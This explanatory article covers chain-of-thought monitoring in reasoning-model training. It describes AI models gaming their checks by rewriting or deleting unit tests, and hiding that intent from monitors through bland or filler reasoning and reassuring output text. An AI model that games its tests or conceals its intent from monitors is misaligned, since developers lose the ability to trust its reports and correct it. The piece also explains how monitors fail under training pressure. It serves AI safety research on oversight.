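# Monitoring Chain-of-Thought in Reinforcement Learning and the Limits on Rewarding Its Content

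## How reasoning models are trained and what a reward can read

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers or acts. Given a mathematics problem or a broken program, it tries an approach in writing, checks it, and may abandon it. This text is the model's chain of thought (CoT), also called its reasoning or trace. It can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

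Most of this text is in ordinary language, so others can read it. Developers have a second model, a monitor, check it for signs that the first model is cheating at its task or deceiving its user. OpenAI runs such monitors on all public traffic in which its GPT-6 Astra model uses tools, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Developers train reasoning models with rewards, and a reward can depend on anything the model writes, including its chain of thought. A developer who sees misbehaviour in the chain of thought can penalise the model for it. The model may then stop misbehaving, or it may only stop writing about it, and someone reading the chain of thought can't tell which happened. How large a reward on the chain of thought can safely be, or whether it should exist at all, depends on mechanics simple enough to work through by hand.

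### One step of training

During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human text. During reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published an unusually full account of this stage. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes a training step in which the current model attempts each of 32 questions 16 times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Here $x$ is the prompt, $z$ is the reasoning and $o$ is the output, meaning the final answer or the actions, so each attempt $i$ is a pair $(z_i, o_i)$. The prompt instructs the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags so that the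 grading software can tell them apart. The grader compares mathematics answers with a known solution and runs code against test cases.

Every attempt now has a reward $r_i$. The algorithm that turns these rewards into an update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. It compares each attempt with the others at the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

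Here $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the $G$ attempts in the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their rewards, and $A_i$ is the attempt's advantage. The algorithm makes attempts that scored above the group's mean (positive advantage) more likely and those that scored below it (negative advantage) less likely. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, to avoid dividing by zero when every attempt in a group gets the same score. A clipping rule and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model limit how much the model changes.

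Suppose the task is to repair a program, and the reward is 1 if all the unit tests pass (small automatic checks on what the code does) and 0 otherwise. The model makes four attempts. Attempt 1 repairs the bug. Attempt 2 leaves the bug alone and rewrites the tests so that they pass regardless. Attempts 3 and 4 try honestly and fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages come out at +1, +1, −1 and −1. (That divides by four inside the standard deviation. Some software divides by three, which gives ±0.87.)

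If all four attempts had passed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from this prompt in that step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage measures only how an attempt compares with the others.

It is more troubling that training reinforced the honest repair and the doctored tests equally. Attempt 2 is an example of reward hacking, earning reward through a flaw in how the task is scored, without doing the task as intended. The problem is older than computers. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, gives an example from 1902, when the government of Hanoi paid citizens for each rat tail they handed in and people began to farm rats.

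### An outcome reward trains the reasoning too

The grader in this example checked only the finished code. This kind of reward is an outcome reward, $R_{\text{out}}(x,o)$, which depends on the prompt $x$ and the output $o$ but not on $z$.

An outcome reward also changes the reasoning, because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, including the reasoning tokens. If attempt 2 contained the thought that rewriting the tests would be easier than fixing the bug, the update makes both the thought and the rewriting more likely. It also reinforces any verbal tic or wrong turn that happened to precede success. Over many attempts, the updates to irrelevant habits should roughly cancel out, since those habits precede failures as well, while the habits that help will accumulate.

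DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, its first model in this line, only for correct final answers and use of the tags, but the model also developed behaviors that the reward did not cover. During training, its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. It began re-examining its own steps, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, which nobody had asked for and which made the traces hard to read.

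If the outcome reward has a flaw, training can reinforce worse habits than these. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models that learned to exploit flawed rewards during training. Their reasoning traces either appeared to comply with the task or shrank to short, uninformative phrases, and the hack appeared only in the output. Most of the monitor's errors were missed hacks.

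An outcome-only reward gives two attempts with the same output the same score, whatever their reasoning traces contain. Training on that reward can still affect which traces become common.

### Rewards that read the reasoning

A CoT reward is any part of the reward whose value depends on the text of the chain of thought. In the simplest case it is a function $C(x,z)$ that the developer adds to the outcome reward:

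$$R(x,z,o) = R_{\text{out}}(x,o) + \lambda\, C(x,z)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the reasoning counts. At $\lambda = 0$ the total is blind to it.

Developers have ordinary reasons to want such a term. A company that shows traces to its users will want them to comply with its usage policies, and one that pays for every token will want them short. DeepSeek wanted readable traces, so for R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it computed the share of words in each chain of thought that were in the target language and added it directly to the total reward, which amounts to $\lambda = 1$. Guo and colleagues report that this slightly reduced the model's performance.

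The rest of R1's reward shows that a developer can choose which parts of a response affect each reward. For helpfulness, the grading model scored only the final summary. DeepSeek did this partly to minimise "interference with the underlying reasoning process". For harmlessness, it scored the whole response, including the reasoning. The harmlessness reward is a CoT reward because changing the reasoning alone could change the score, though strictly it should be written $C(x,z,o)$, since it also depends on the output. The reward for using the tags is a borderline case because it depends on whether the reasoning is between the right tags, but not on what the reasoning says.

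Back in the four-attempt example, let a monitor read the traces and return $C = -1$ when the reasoning reveals a hack and 0 otherwise. Attempt 2 openly discussed rewriting the tests. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the numbers become:

| Attempt | $R_{\text{out}}$ | $C$ | Total | Advantage, outcome only | Advantage, with CoT reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repairs the bug | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1.51 |
| 2. Rewrites the tests, says so | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | +1 | +0.30 |
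| 3. Fails honestly | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.90 |
| 4. Fails honestly | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.90 |

Training now reinforces the honest repair five times as strongly as the hack, as the developer wanted. At this weight, though, the hack still scores higher than an honest failure, so training continues to encourage it. Another attempt, not shown in the table, could rewrite the tests after a bland trace about checking a few files. Its $C$ would be 0 and its total 1, the same as for the honest repair. Baker and colleagues found that a model under this kind of pressure can learn to behave this way, which they call obfuscated reward hacking.

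### Measuring a monitor

Recall is the share of actual misbehaviour that a monitor flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. If 100 of a model's attempts are hacks and the monitor flags 120 attempts, 90 of them correctly, the monitor's recall is 90% (90 of 100) and its precision is 75% (90 of 120).

In one OpenAI training run that Baker and colleagues describe, a monitor that could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions had 95% recall on two widespread hacks. The same monitor had 60% recall when it saw only the actions. Precision was similar, at 77% with the reasoning and 81% without it.

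Precision depends on how common the misbehaviour is, which makes it an awkward measure for comparing models, or one model at different stages of training. The monitor in the invented example wrongly flags 30 of 900 innocent attempts. On a better-behaved model with only 10 hacks in 1,000 attempts, the same monitor would catch 9 hacks and wrongly flag about 33 innocent attempts. Its precision would drop from 75% to 21%, even though neither the monitor nor the legibility of the traces had got worse.

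Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from December 2025, deal with this by multiplying recall, or the true positive rate (TPR), by the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of innocent attempts that the monitor leaves unflagged:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

In the invented example this gives 0.9 × 0.967, or about 0.87, for both models. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. OpenAI now reports this number in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models.

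### Monitorability, faithfulness and legibility

Researchers once asked mainly whether a chain of thought was faithful, meaning that it accurately represented the process that produced the answer. Baker and colleagues argue that this standard is too demanding, because probably only the model's full internal activations could represent the entire process, and nobody knows how to determine the true process to check against. They also point out that models affect the world through their outputs, which people can label.

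Their alternative is monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a chosen property $v$ of the model's behaviour from the information it is given. For example, $v$ could be "this attempt tampers with the tests". A prediction of $v$ from the reasoning $z$ can go wrong in two ways.

The trace may lack the relevant information. Baker and colleagues define a trace $z$ as faithful with respect to a property $v$ if it contains all the information relevant to predicting $v$ (in statistical terms, if $z$ is a sufficient statistic for $v$). This narrows the usual meaning of "faithful" to a single property, so a trace can be faithful with respect to the tests while leaving out everything else.

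A trace is illegible to a monitor when it contains the relevant information in a form the monitor can't use. For example, a monitor that understands only English would miss even a full confession in a trace written in French.

These failures are harder to tell apart in practice than to define. If a monitor predicts $v$ accurately, the trace must be both faithful with respect to $v$ and legible to that monitor. If one monitor fails where another succeeds, the trace contained the information but the first monitor couldn't read it. But if every existing monitor fails, the information may be absent, or a better monitor might be able to read it. Monitorability is therefore always a property of a model and a monitor together, and changing either can change the score. Later work, including *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), has kept this usage.

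A trace can omit part of a computation and still be fully monitorable. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that does long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor capable of basic multiplication can still follow every step.

### Why reasoning that nobody rewards tends to be informative

A model's chain of thought is not guaranteed to reveal what the model is about to do. The argument that it usually will, as long as it isn't used to compute the reward, is based on how the two stages of training fit together.

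Pretraining teaches the model the patterns of human writing, in which matching acts tend to follow stated intentions. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that has just written "This seems hard, let me try to skip some of the unit tests". In ordinary text, a hack is more likely to follow that sentence than a genuine fix. Reinforcement learning then searches for reasoning that leads to high-reward outputs. If the most useful reasoning is in plain language and about the task, training will strengthen it. A model that hacks more successfully after thinking the hack through in words will therefore learn to reason that way.

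OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also notes that a reasoning model trained with an outcome reward is not penalized for writing a bad plan in its trace. When a user asks an ordinary chat model to think step by step, however, the steps are part of its answer, so the training that makes answers polite and harmless also applies to them.

A further argument comes from the design of the networks. A standard transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, so when a computation is too long for one pass, the model has to write intermediate results out as tokens and read them back in. Some newer designs loop through the same layers, and a September 2026 forum post, *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, argues that some of these could carry long reasoning in stored internal values while the visible text was filler. Fortune's *Reports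 OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covered reports that GPT-6 Astra uses looping, though the safety experts it quoted worried more about the precedent than about Astra's own legibility.

All of this makes informative reasoning likely under an outcome reward. None of it makes the reasoning complete.

### How much the reasoning leaves out

In the usual test, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint towards a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions that influence.

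*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. The acknowledgement rate was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation, and the kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

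Young also retested DeepSeek-R1 and measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure for a model of the same name. This increase does not show that models have improved, because the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more generous about what counted as an acknowledgement, and the model may have changed since 2025. A cruder scoring method applied to the same responses gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Despite these differences, the results show that models often leave out something that changed their answer. Copying a hint takes no working, so the test measures a kind of influence that a model has little need to write about.

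Even so, using a rough keyword count, Young found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers.

OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. Much of the gap came from shorter traces that omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needs, and Astra more often wrote nothing, or almost nothing, before acting. Astra also needs written reasoning less. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute without written reasoning, Sol could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, while Astra could solve half of those that take 30.9 minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant reward graded Astra's reasoning directly.

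## What happened when a monitor of reasoning became part of the reward

OpenAI's public advice against grading a model's reasoning dates from March 2025, when Baker and colleagues published two experiments. In the first, a monitor read a frontier model's reasoning during training but did not affect its reward, and the model wrote openly about its hacks. In the second, the monitor's verdict became part of the reward for a weaker model, which worked on tasks that the researchers had made easy to cheat at. That model learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning.

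People had predicted something like the second result for years. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a blog commentary from the same month, quotes a 2022 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, that training against a detector of bad thoughts will produce both better thoughts and bad ones that the detector can't find. The warning didn't include an estimate of the proportions.

### A monitor that only watched

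The frontier model belonged to the same class as o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI's early reasoning models. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the model received a partly written code repository in each task and had to make all the unit tests pass. It alternated between reasoning and actions such as opening or editing a file. The monitor was GPT-4o, a general chat model, which received a simple prompt along with the frontier model's reasoning, actions and final output.

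During the run, the model found two hacks that worked in nearly all of its training environments. Both kept the tests from checking the code properly, so code that didn't work could pass. Each time, the hacking rate rose until engineers noticed the hack and fixed the bug that allowed it, then fell sharply. Less often, the model recovered a solution left in the files by accident, or returned the values the tests expected without computing them.

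The recall figures of 95% with the reasoning and 60% from the actions alone come from these two hacks. The actions-only monitor caught almost nothing that the other one missed. A plan that begins "Let's hack" is obvious to any reader, while the edit that follows may look like ordinary maintenance. OpenAI expected the gap between the monitors to widen as models' actions became more complex. In Guan and colleagues' later, larger set of tests, a monitor reading only the reasoning also did much better than one reading only the actions, and a monitor reading both generally did best.

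Measuring recall requires counting the hacks the monitor missed, so the labels can't come from the monitor. Independent labelling was feasible here because each of the two hacks has a recognisable form in the code, and anyone who knows that form can label an attempt without reading the reasoning. The 95% recall therefore applies only to hacks people had already identified, and recall on undiscovered hacks could be much lower.

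The precision figures, 77% with the reasoning and 81% without it, deserve less trust. They depend on deciding whether each flagged attempt was a hack, which is not always clear. If the monitor correctly flags a third kind of hack, labels that cover only the two known hacks would count the flag as a mistake. The model may also plan a hack, try it, fail, and then submit honest code. In tests where Guan and colleagues instructed models to carry out sabotage as a side task, the monitors often flagged models that had tried and failed, and the labels counted those flags as false alarms. Labeling decisions like these could account for the whole four-point difference in precision between OpenAI's two monitors.

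The first monitor wasn't part of the reward, but it still influenced the run because the engineers fixed bugs it had helped them find. Baker and colleagues pointed out that if developers fix only the hacks a monitor catches, the model can still learn the hacks the monitor misses. They had seen no evidence of this happening.

### A monitor inside the reward

If a monitor catches 95% of hacks, a developer might withhold reward from the attempts it flags, expecting hacking to decline.

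To test this, the researchers switched to a less capable model and changed the environment. The model could now cheat by editing the tests that graded it instead of writing code that worked, although its instructions told it not to edit them. This hack was useful because it was crude enough for the researchers to recognise regardless of what the reasoning contained.

One model, the baseline, trained on the outcome reward alone. For the other, the researchers added a monitor that could read only the reasoning $z$, and not the actions or the final output. Let $m(z)$ be 1 if the monitor flags the reasoning and 0 if it doesn't. The new reward was

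$$R(x,z,o) = R_{\text{out}}(x,o)\,\bigl(1 - m(z)\bigr)$$

An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag it. Otherwise it earned 0, even if it passed the tests.

The baseline model cheated more as training went on. The model with the added monitor cheated less than the baseline and produced more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor flagged almost none of it. Obfuscated reward hacking is named for this result.

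OpenAI published a sample of reasoning from each model. In the first, the baseline model bluntly proposed making the test software skip every test, then did so. In the second, the other model began with "Nothing problematic here" and worked through a plausible diagnosis of why a counter had the wrong value. Near the end, it proposed a fix to the code, "or test adapted to behavior". It then deleted the check from the test and left a comment about adjusting the expectation.

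The second trace may not contain a hidden code. Deleting a check takes no planning, so the model could write an ordinary diagnosis of the bug and then cheat anyway, since the cheating didn't depend on the diagnosis. Some early readers suspected a code, partly because the trace was long and partly because the word "depurate", meaning to purify, appeared in the middle of the debugging. At least one of them later accepted the simpler explanation.

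The reward calculation is enough to explain this behavior, without assuming that the model decided to deceive its monitor. Suppose a task is too hard for the model and it makes four attempts. It cheats openly in the first, cheats without revealing it in its reasoning in the second, and fails honestly in the other two. The monitor penalizes the open cheat, so the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0. Under the group-relative rule that DeepSeek used, the hidden cheat gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three attempts get −0.58 each. Training therefore discourages the open cheat exactly as much as the honest failures and reinforces only the hidden cheat, which is the attempt the developer would least like to see.

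There is also a little direct evidence of what the models wrote about their own training, though it comes from the frontier run. Baker and colleagues searched that run for reasoning that mentioned things like the model's reward function. The search flagged a few hundred samples over all of training, and most were false alarms.

### Filtering attempts instead of training on them

A developer can use the same monitor without making it part of the reward. In rejection sampling, the model trains on the outcome reward alone. When deployed, it attempts each task several times, and the developer discards the attempts the monitor flags and uses one of the rest. Baker and colleagues compared rejection sampling, with up to 32 attempts per task, to training with the monitor in the reward.

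Early in training, the model with the monitor in its reward solved more tasks properly than the baseline and hacked no more often. From about a quarter of the way through, it began to hack more as it learned to cheat without being flagged. For part of the middle of training, filtering the baseline's attempts seems to have worked better than training on the monitor, given enough attempts to choose from. By the end, filtering didn't help much either.

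The two methods fail for different reasons. Filtering doesn't change the model's weights, so the model never learns from the monitor's mistakes. It also can't make any kind of attempt more than 32 times as common, however the developer chooses one attempt out of 32. If one attempt in a million is a hack with an innocent-looking trace, filtering can raise that to at most 32 in a million. Training has no such limit. Each update starts from the model the last one produced, so a rare kind of attempt that keeps earning reward can become the usual one.

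Filtering fails when too few of the model's attempts are honest. As an invented example, take a monitor that catches 95% of hacks and never flags an honest attempt, and a model that hacks in 90% of its attempts. Out of every 1,000 attempts, 855 are hacks that the monitor flags, 45 are hacks that it misses and 100 are honest, so 31% of the attempts that survive the filter are hacks. If outcome training then pushes the hacking rate to 99%, 83% of surviving attempts are hacks, and on about one task in seven the monitor flags all 32 attempts, leaving none to use. Any monitor that misses some hacks will show the same pattern. Drawing more attempts per task makes it more likely that at least one survives, but the expected share of hacks among the survivors stays the same.

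### Why a developer could not tell when to stop

If training on the monitor helps at first and hurts later, the natural plan is to stop before it starts to hurt, but that point is hard to find.

A toy model makes it easier to see why. Suppose each attempt is one of three kinds. An honest attempt solves the task 30% of the time, so its average reward is 0.3. An open hack always passes the tests, but the monitor flags 95% of open hacks, so the average reward is 0.05. A quiet hack, whose reasoning doesn't mention the hack, always passes and never gets a flag, so it earns 1. At the start, 59% of attempts are honest, 40% are open hacks and 1% are quiet hacks. Let training make each kind more common in proportion to an exponential of its reward:

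$$p_k(t) \propto p_k(0)\, e^{\,t\, r_k}$$

Here $p_k(t)$ is the share of attempts of kind $k$ after an amount of training $t$, and $r_k$ is the average reward for that kind. Real training is messier, but this much is enough to produce the pattern:

| Training $t$ | Hacks | Hacks without the monitor | Genuine solutions | Monitor's recall | Attempts flagged | Attempts rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
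| 0 | 41% | 41% | 18% | 93% | 38% | 21% |
| 2 | 32% | 74% | 20% | 81% | 26% | 26% |
| 4 | 35% | 92% | 20% | 45% | 16% | 39% |
| 6 | 56% | 98% | 13% | 11% | 6% | 63% |

Hacking falls and then rises, but it always stays below the level it would have reached without the monitor. Genuine solutions rise and then fall. The best time to stop is around $t = 3$.

In an ordinary training run, a developer has only the last two columns. The share of flagged attempts falls and the share of rewarded attempts rises throughout, with no change of direction at $t = 3$. A run that was really training the model to stop hacking would produce the same two trends. The columns that would distinguish the two cases all require knowing which attempts were hacks.

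Baker and colleagues could tell when the model was hacking because they had built the environment around a hack they could recognise. For the complex code that frontier models write, it may be impossible to label hacks reliably. A developer who could do so easily would hardly need the monitor in the reward, since the label could go there directly. If labelling takes a lot of work, engineers could still check a random sample of the attempts that the monitor had passed, and stop the run when hacks began to appear. This works only if the people checking can recognise the hacks, and OpenAI doubts that a person can usefully review 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. OpenAI accepts in its summary that light pressure on the reasoning can improve a model, but urges "extreme caution" even then, because developers will struggle to measure when the model starts hiding its intent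 to hack.

Later experiments support this with a different kind of monitor. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems. The model could see one test for each problem and could hack by writing code that satisfied only that test. Hidden tests exposed the hacks. Since a hacked answer needs little reasoning, training penalized the model for settling on an answer too early. To measure this, the training software cut each trace short at one or more points and checked how often the model would already give its eventual answer.

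Six runs used this penalty, in two versions with three random seeds each. The median penalty score at the end was zero in all six, but the share of attempts that were hacks ranged from 9% to 94%. Within one version, runs that differed only in the random seed ended up at opposite extremes. In one version, the run that hacked almost every time had a lower average penalty score (0.020) than the two that didn't (0.127 and 0.154). The models had learned to open their reasoning with generic planning and filler, so that the hack came after the cut. Six runs of a small model can't establish how common this is, but they do show that the median penalty can be zero whether a model hacks rarely or almost always. Zhou and Tao conclude that a developer needs a check on behaviour that is separate from the monitor.

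### How much the experiment proves

The most serious objection to the second experiment is that the monitor couldn't see the model's actions. Editing a test is a highly visible hack, and a monitor that read the edits would probably have caught nearly all of them. OpenAI acknowledges that the model could hack this way only because the monitor was limited to reading its reasoning, a restriction that isolated the effect of pressure on the reasoning. Production monitors, including the one in the first experiment, normally see the whole record, so the near-zero recall doesn't predict how well a monitor with that access would perform after the same training.

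Others replied that a full monitor would only delay the problem. Once training has removed useful evidence from the reasoning, a monitor that reads both the reasoning and the actions can in practice rely only on the actions. That would be enough for the easy hack in the second experiment, but for the two hacks in the frontier run, recall would fall from about 95% towards 60%. Nobody ran this comparison in the original study, so the size of the drop is a guess, but the reply seems right about its cause.

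Actions are vulnerable to the same pressure. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model that wrote no chain of thought, so monitors could use only its answers or its internal activations. In a coding task where the model could tamper with the tests, most runs ended in hacking even though the model was penalized each time a monitor flagged it. One monitor was a much larger language model that read the answers. Under its penalties, hacks came to include more reassuring material, and the share with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. Each such feature was only weakly linked to the monitor's mistakes. The monitor's prompt also described reward hacking in general without mentioning this loophole, so a better-informed monitor might have stayed effective for longer. Guan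 and colleagues report a small number of similar cases from OpenAI's frontier training, in which text in a model's final response fooled the monitor. The text looked as if it had developed to please a reward model.

Wong and colleagues also tried an artificial monitor that gave the correct answer except in a fixed share of cases, chosen at random. At 70% or 90% accuracy, this monitor matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Real monitors repeat the same mistakes, which the model learns to exploit during training, while random mistakes have no pattern to learn. The monitor in OpenAI's second experiment had this kind of systematic error, since it missed every hack that the reasoning didn't mention. Its accuracy at the start of training was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy at the end.

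Another objection is that the penalty for cheating was too small. A flagged cheat received a reward of 0, the same as an honest failure, so the model risked almost nothing by cheating on a task it was almost sure to fail honestly. If it would solve the task honestly 2% of the time and the monitor would catch 90% of its cheating, the average reward would be 0.10 for cheating and 0.02 for honest attempts. With a reward of −1 for being caught, cheating would have averaged −0.80, and the model might have given up hacking before it discovered how to hack without revealing it in its reasoning.

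A harsher penalty might have stopped the hacking altogether, but Baker and colleagues didn't test one. Wong and colleagues later found that monitors which intervened more often or more harshly suppressed hacking better, but that models also learned to evade them more often. A harsher penalty lowers the reward for hacks the monitor catches, which discourages them but also increases the relative advantage of hacks it misses. The outcome therefore probably depends on whether the model produces any hacks the monitor misses before it stops hacking altogether.

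That in turn depends on the environment, and OpenAI's was highly favourable to hacking because the hack was always available and took no skill. In a setting where the model rarely comes across a hack, penalising the few open attempts could stop the hacking before the model learns to do it without revealing it in its reasoning. If the intended task is easy enough, the model may learn to do it properly and never explore the hack. Wong and colleagues found some support for this last point, since including easier problems in training reduced hacking both with and without a monitor.

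A later OpenAI experiment came closer to ordinary conditions. Guan and colleagues trained a model about the size of o4-mini on a broad mix of tasks and penalised reasoning that discussed any of three topics, one of them reward hacking. Monitorability fell slightly in one of their 13 evaluations, the one built on impossible coding tasks, and they saw no general decline. They suspect the effect was small because the three topics seldom came up in the training tasks, so the penalty rarely applied. This is mildly reassuring about a narrow penalty applied by accident. It is less informative about a developer who adds a penalty because hacking has become common, which was the situation in the original study. The original finding also doesn't depend on one environment. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) saw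 a model trained on hard mathematics problems learn to fool its monitor with genuine-looking reasoning.

The monitor in the original experiment also stayed the same throughout training. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, took the main lesson to be that training against a static monitor will probably produce an obfuscated reward hacker. That lesson does not cover a monitor that developers retrain as the model changes. *The Most Forbidden Technique* predicts the same result for a changing monitor, but offers no experiment to support this. Retraining would require new examples of hacks that the current monitor misses, and a developer who could collect those reliably would already have the label that was missing before.

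The simplicity of the hack is a harder objection to answer. A model can delete a check without writing out a plan first, so the veto could remove the plan from its reasoning without stopping the hack. But a model that has to find a flaw in an unfamiliar codebase and build an exploit in several steps may need to work those steps out in writing, which the monitor would penalise. Under a veto, the model would have to find another way to write the steps down, hack less well, or stop hacking.

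## When a reward on reasoning leads a model to hide it

Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning only sometimes teaches it to hide that reasoning. OpenAI's first attempt to put a monitor in the reward produced hidden cheating, while its later penalty on three topics, across a broad mix of tasks, barely changed monitorability. Two conditions for hiding explain much of the difference. The reward on the reasoning has to conflict with the outcome reward, so that the model can't earn both while reasoning openly. It also has to be easy for the model to leave out the incriminating reasoning and still do whatever earns the outcome reward.

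### Aligned, orthogonal and conflicting rewards

Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah of Google DeepMind set out the first condition in 2026. They divide the total reward into an outcome reward and a CoT reward. The CoT reward acts on the text by favouring some words over others. The outcome reward acts on the computation behind the text, since the model has to do whatever work leads to a high-scoring output. They then ask whether the favoured words can describe the necessary work.

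A reward on the chain of thought (CoT) conflicts with the outcome reward if no text that earns a high CoT reward can describe the computation needed for a high outcome reward. The usual example is a penalty for mentioning a hack on a task where the model passes the tests by hacking.

The rewards are orthogonal if at least one text can satisfy both. Suppose the CoT reward favors reasoning written entirely in capital letters. The model can still write, in capitals, that it is about to hack the unit tests, so the monitor works just as well as before.

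The rewards are aligned if writing text that earns a high CoT reward requires the model to do computation that improves its output. Rewarding sound reasoning steps, known as process supervision, can work this way, because a model that writes out a valid derivation has done most of the reasoning needed to find the answer.

Let $H$ be the set of traces that earn a high CoT reward, and let $D$ be the set of traces that accurately describe some computation that earns a high outcome reward. The rewards are in conflict when $H \cap D$ is empty and orthogonal when it isn't. They are aligned when writing a trace in $H$ causes the output to improve. An aligned pair will usually also meet the definition of an orthogonal one.

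Sorting real rewards this way takes more care than the examples suggest, because $D$ depends on the task and on what the model can do:

| CoT reward | Can an open trace earn it? | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Reason in capital letters | Yes | Orthogonal |
| Reason in the user's language | Yes | Orthogonal |
| Don't mention hacking; honest fix within reach | Yes, by describing the fix | Orthogonal |
| Don't mention hacking; only the hack can pass | No | In conflict |
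| Write sound steps; reliable grader | Yes, and the steps improve the answer | Aligned |
| Be brief; room for every necessary step | Yes | Orthogonal |
| Be brief; too little room | No | In conflict |

If the model can repair a bug honestly, a plain description of the repair earns both the reward for passing the tests and the reward on its reasoning. If the bug is too hard to repair but the model can pass by tampering with the tests, any accurate description of a passing attempt mentions the tampering, and the monitor penalizes it. The same monitor, given the same weight in the reward, can therefore be harmless on easy tasks and harmful on hard ones. This fits the finding by Wong and colleagues that including easier problems in training reduced hacking.

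If the grader can't distinguish valid steps from merely plausible ones, a reward for sound steps also rewards plausible steps, which the model can write without computing anything useful. The mathematics model that learned to fool its monitor in Anwar and colleagues' study wrote this kind of reasoning.

An orthogonal reward can still reduce performance. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language did so slightly, even though the model could still describe any computation.

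### Length penalties

A length penalty saves tokens, but it is also a CoT reward and can conflict with the outcome reward. This risk is easy to miss because the penalty ignores the content of the reasoning.

Take a simple version that charges a fixed price for each token:

$$R(x,z,o) = R_{\text{out}}(x,o) - \beta\,|z|$$

Here $|z|$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning and $\beta$ is the penalty per token. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.0001, and the model usually uses 500 tokens to explain what it is about to do and why. Dropping the explanation reduces the penalty by 0.05. If the explanation raised the model's chance of success by two percentage points, dropping it also lowers the average outcome reward by 0.02. The shorter trace earns 0.03 more on average, so training will favour it even though the model solves slightly fewer tasks.

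The model will tend to drop the words it needs least, and these may be the words a monitor relies on, such as an open statement of a plan to hack.

How much reasoning a model can safely cut depends on the task. Each task has a shortest trace that still describes the necessary computation in a form the monitor can read. A limit above that length removes only repetition and false starts, but a lower limit puts the rewards in conflict. If a developer applies one limit to a mix of tasks, the conflict will appear first on the tasks that need the longest reasoning, where the reasoning is also most useful to a monitor.

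There is some evidence that shortening the chain of thought makes it harder to monitor in practice. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) tested a repair method on three models with degraded reasoning, one of which had become less monitorable because its chain of thought was compressed. Guan and colleagues had already found that longer traces were generally easier to monitor.

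### Two tests of the framework

Kaufmann and colleagues tested their classification on two tasks. In the first, a model had to follow a sequence of coin flips and work out the coin's final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. The second involved code with a backdoor, a deliberate flaw that lets someone get past a program's security, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. The researchers paired each task's outcome reward with different CoT rewards and predicted the effect of each pair before training. They used ordinary reinforcement learning and an in-context version, in which the model adapts to rewards in its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

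As predicted, monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the orthogonal and aligned ones. On the coin-flip task, a conflicting length penalty led the model to use abbreviations, and a reader could no longer tell unambiguously what the model was reasoning about. The trace may still have contained everything the model needed, even though the monitor could no longer reliably interpret it.

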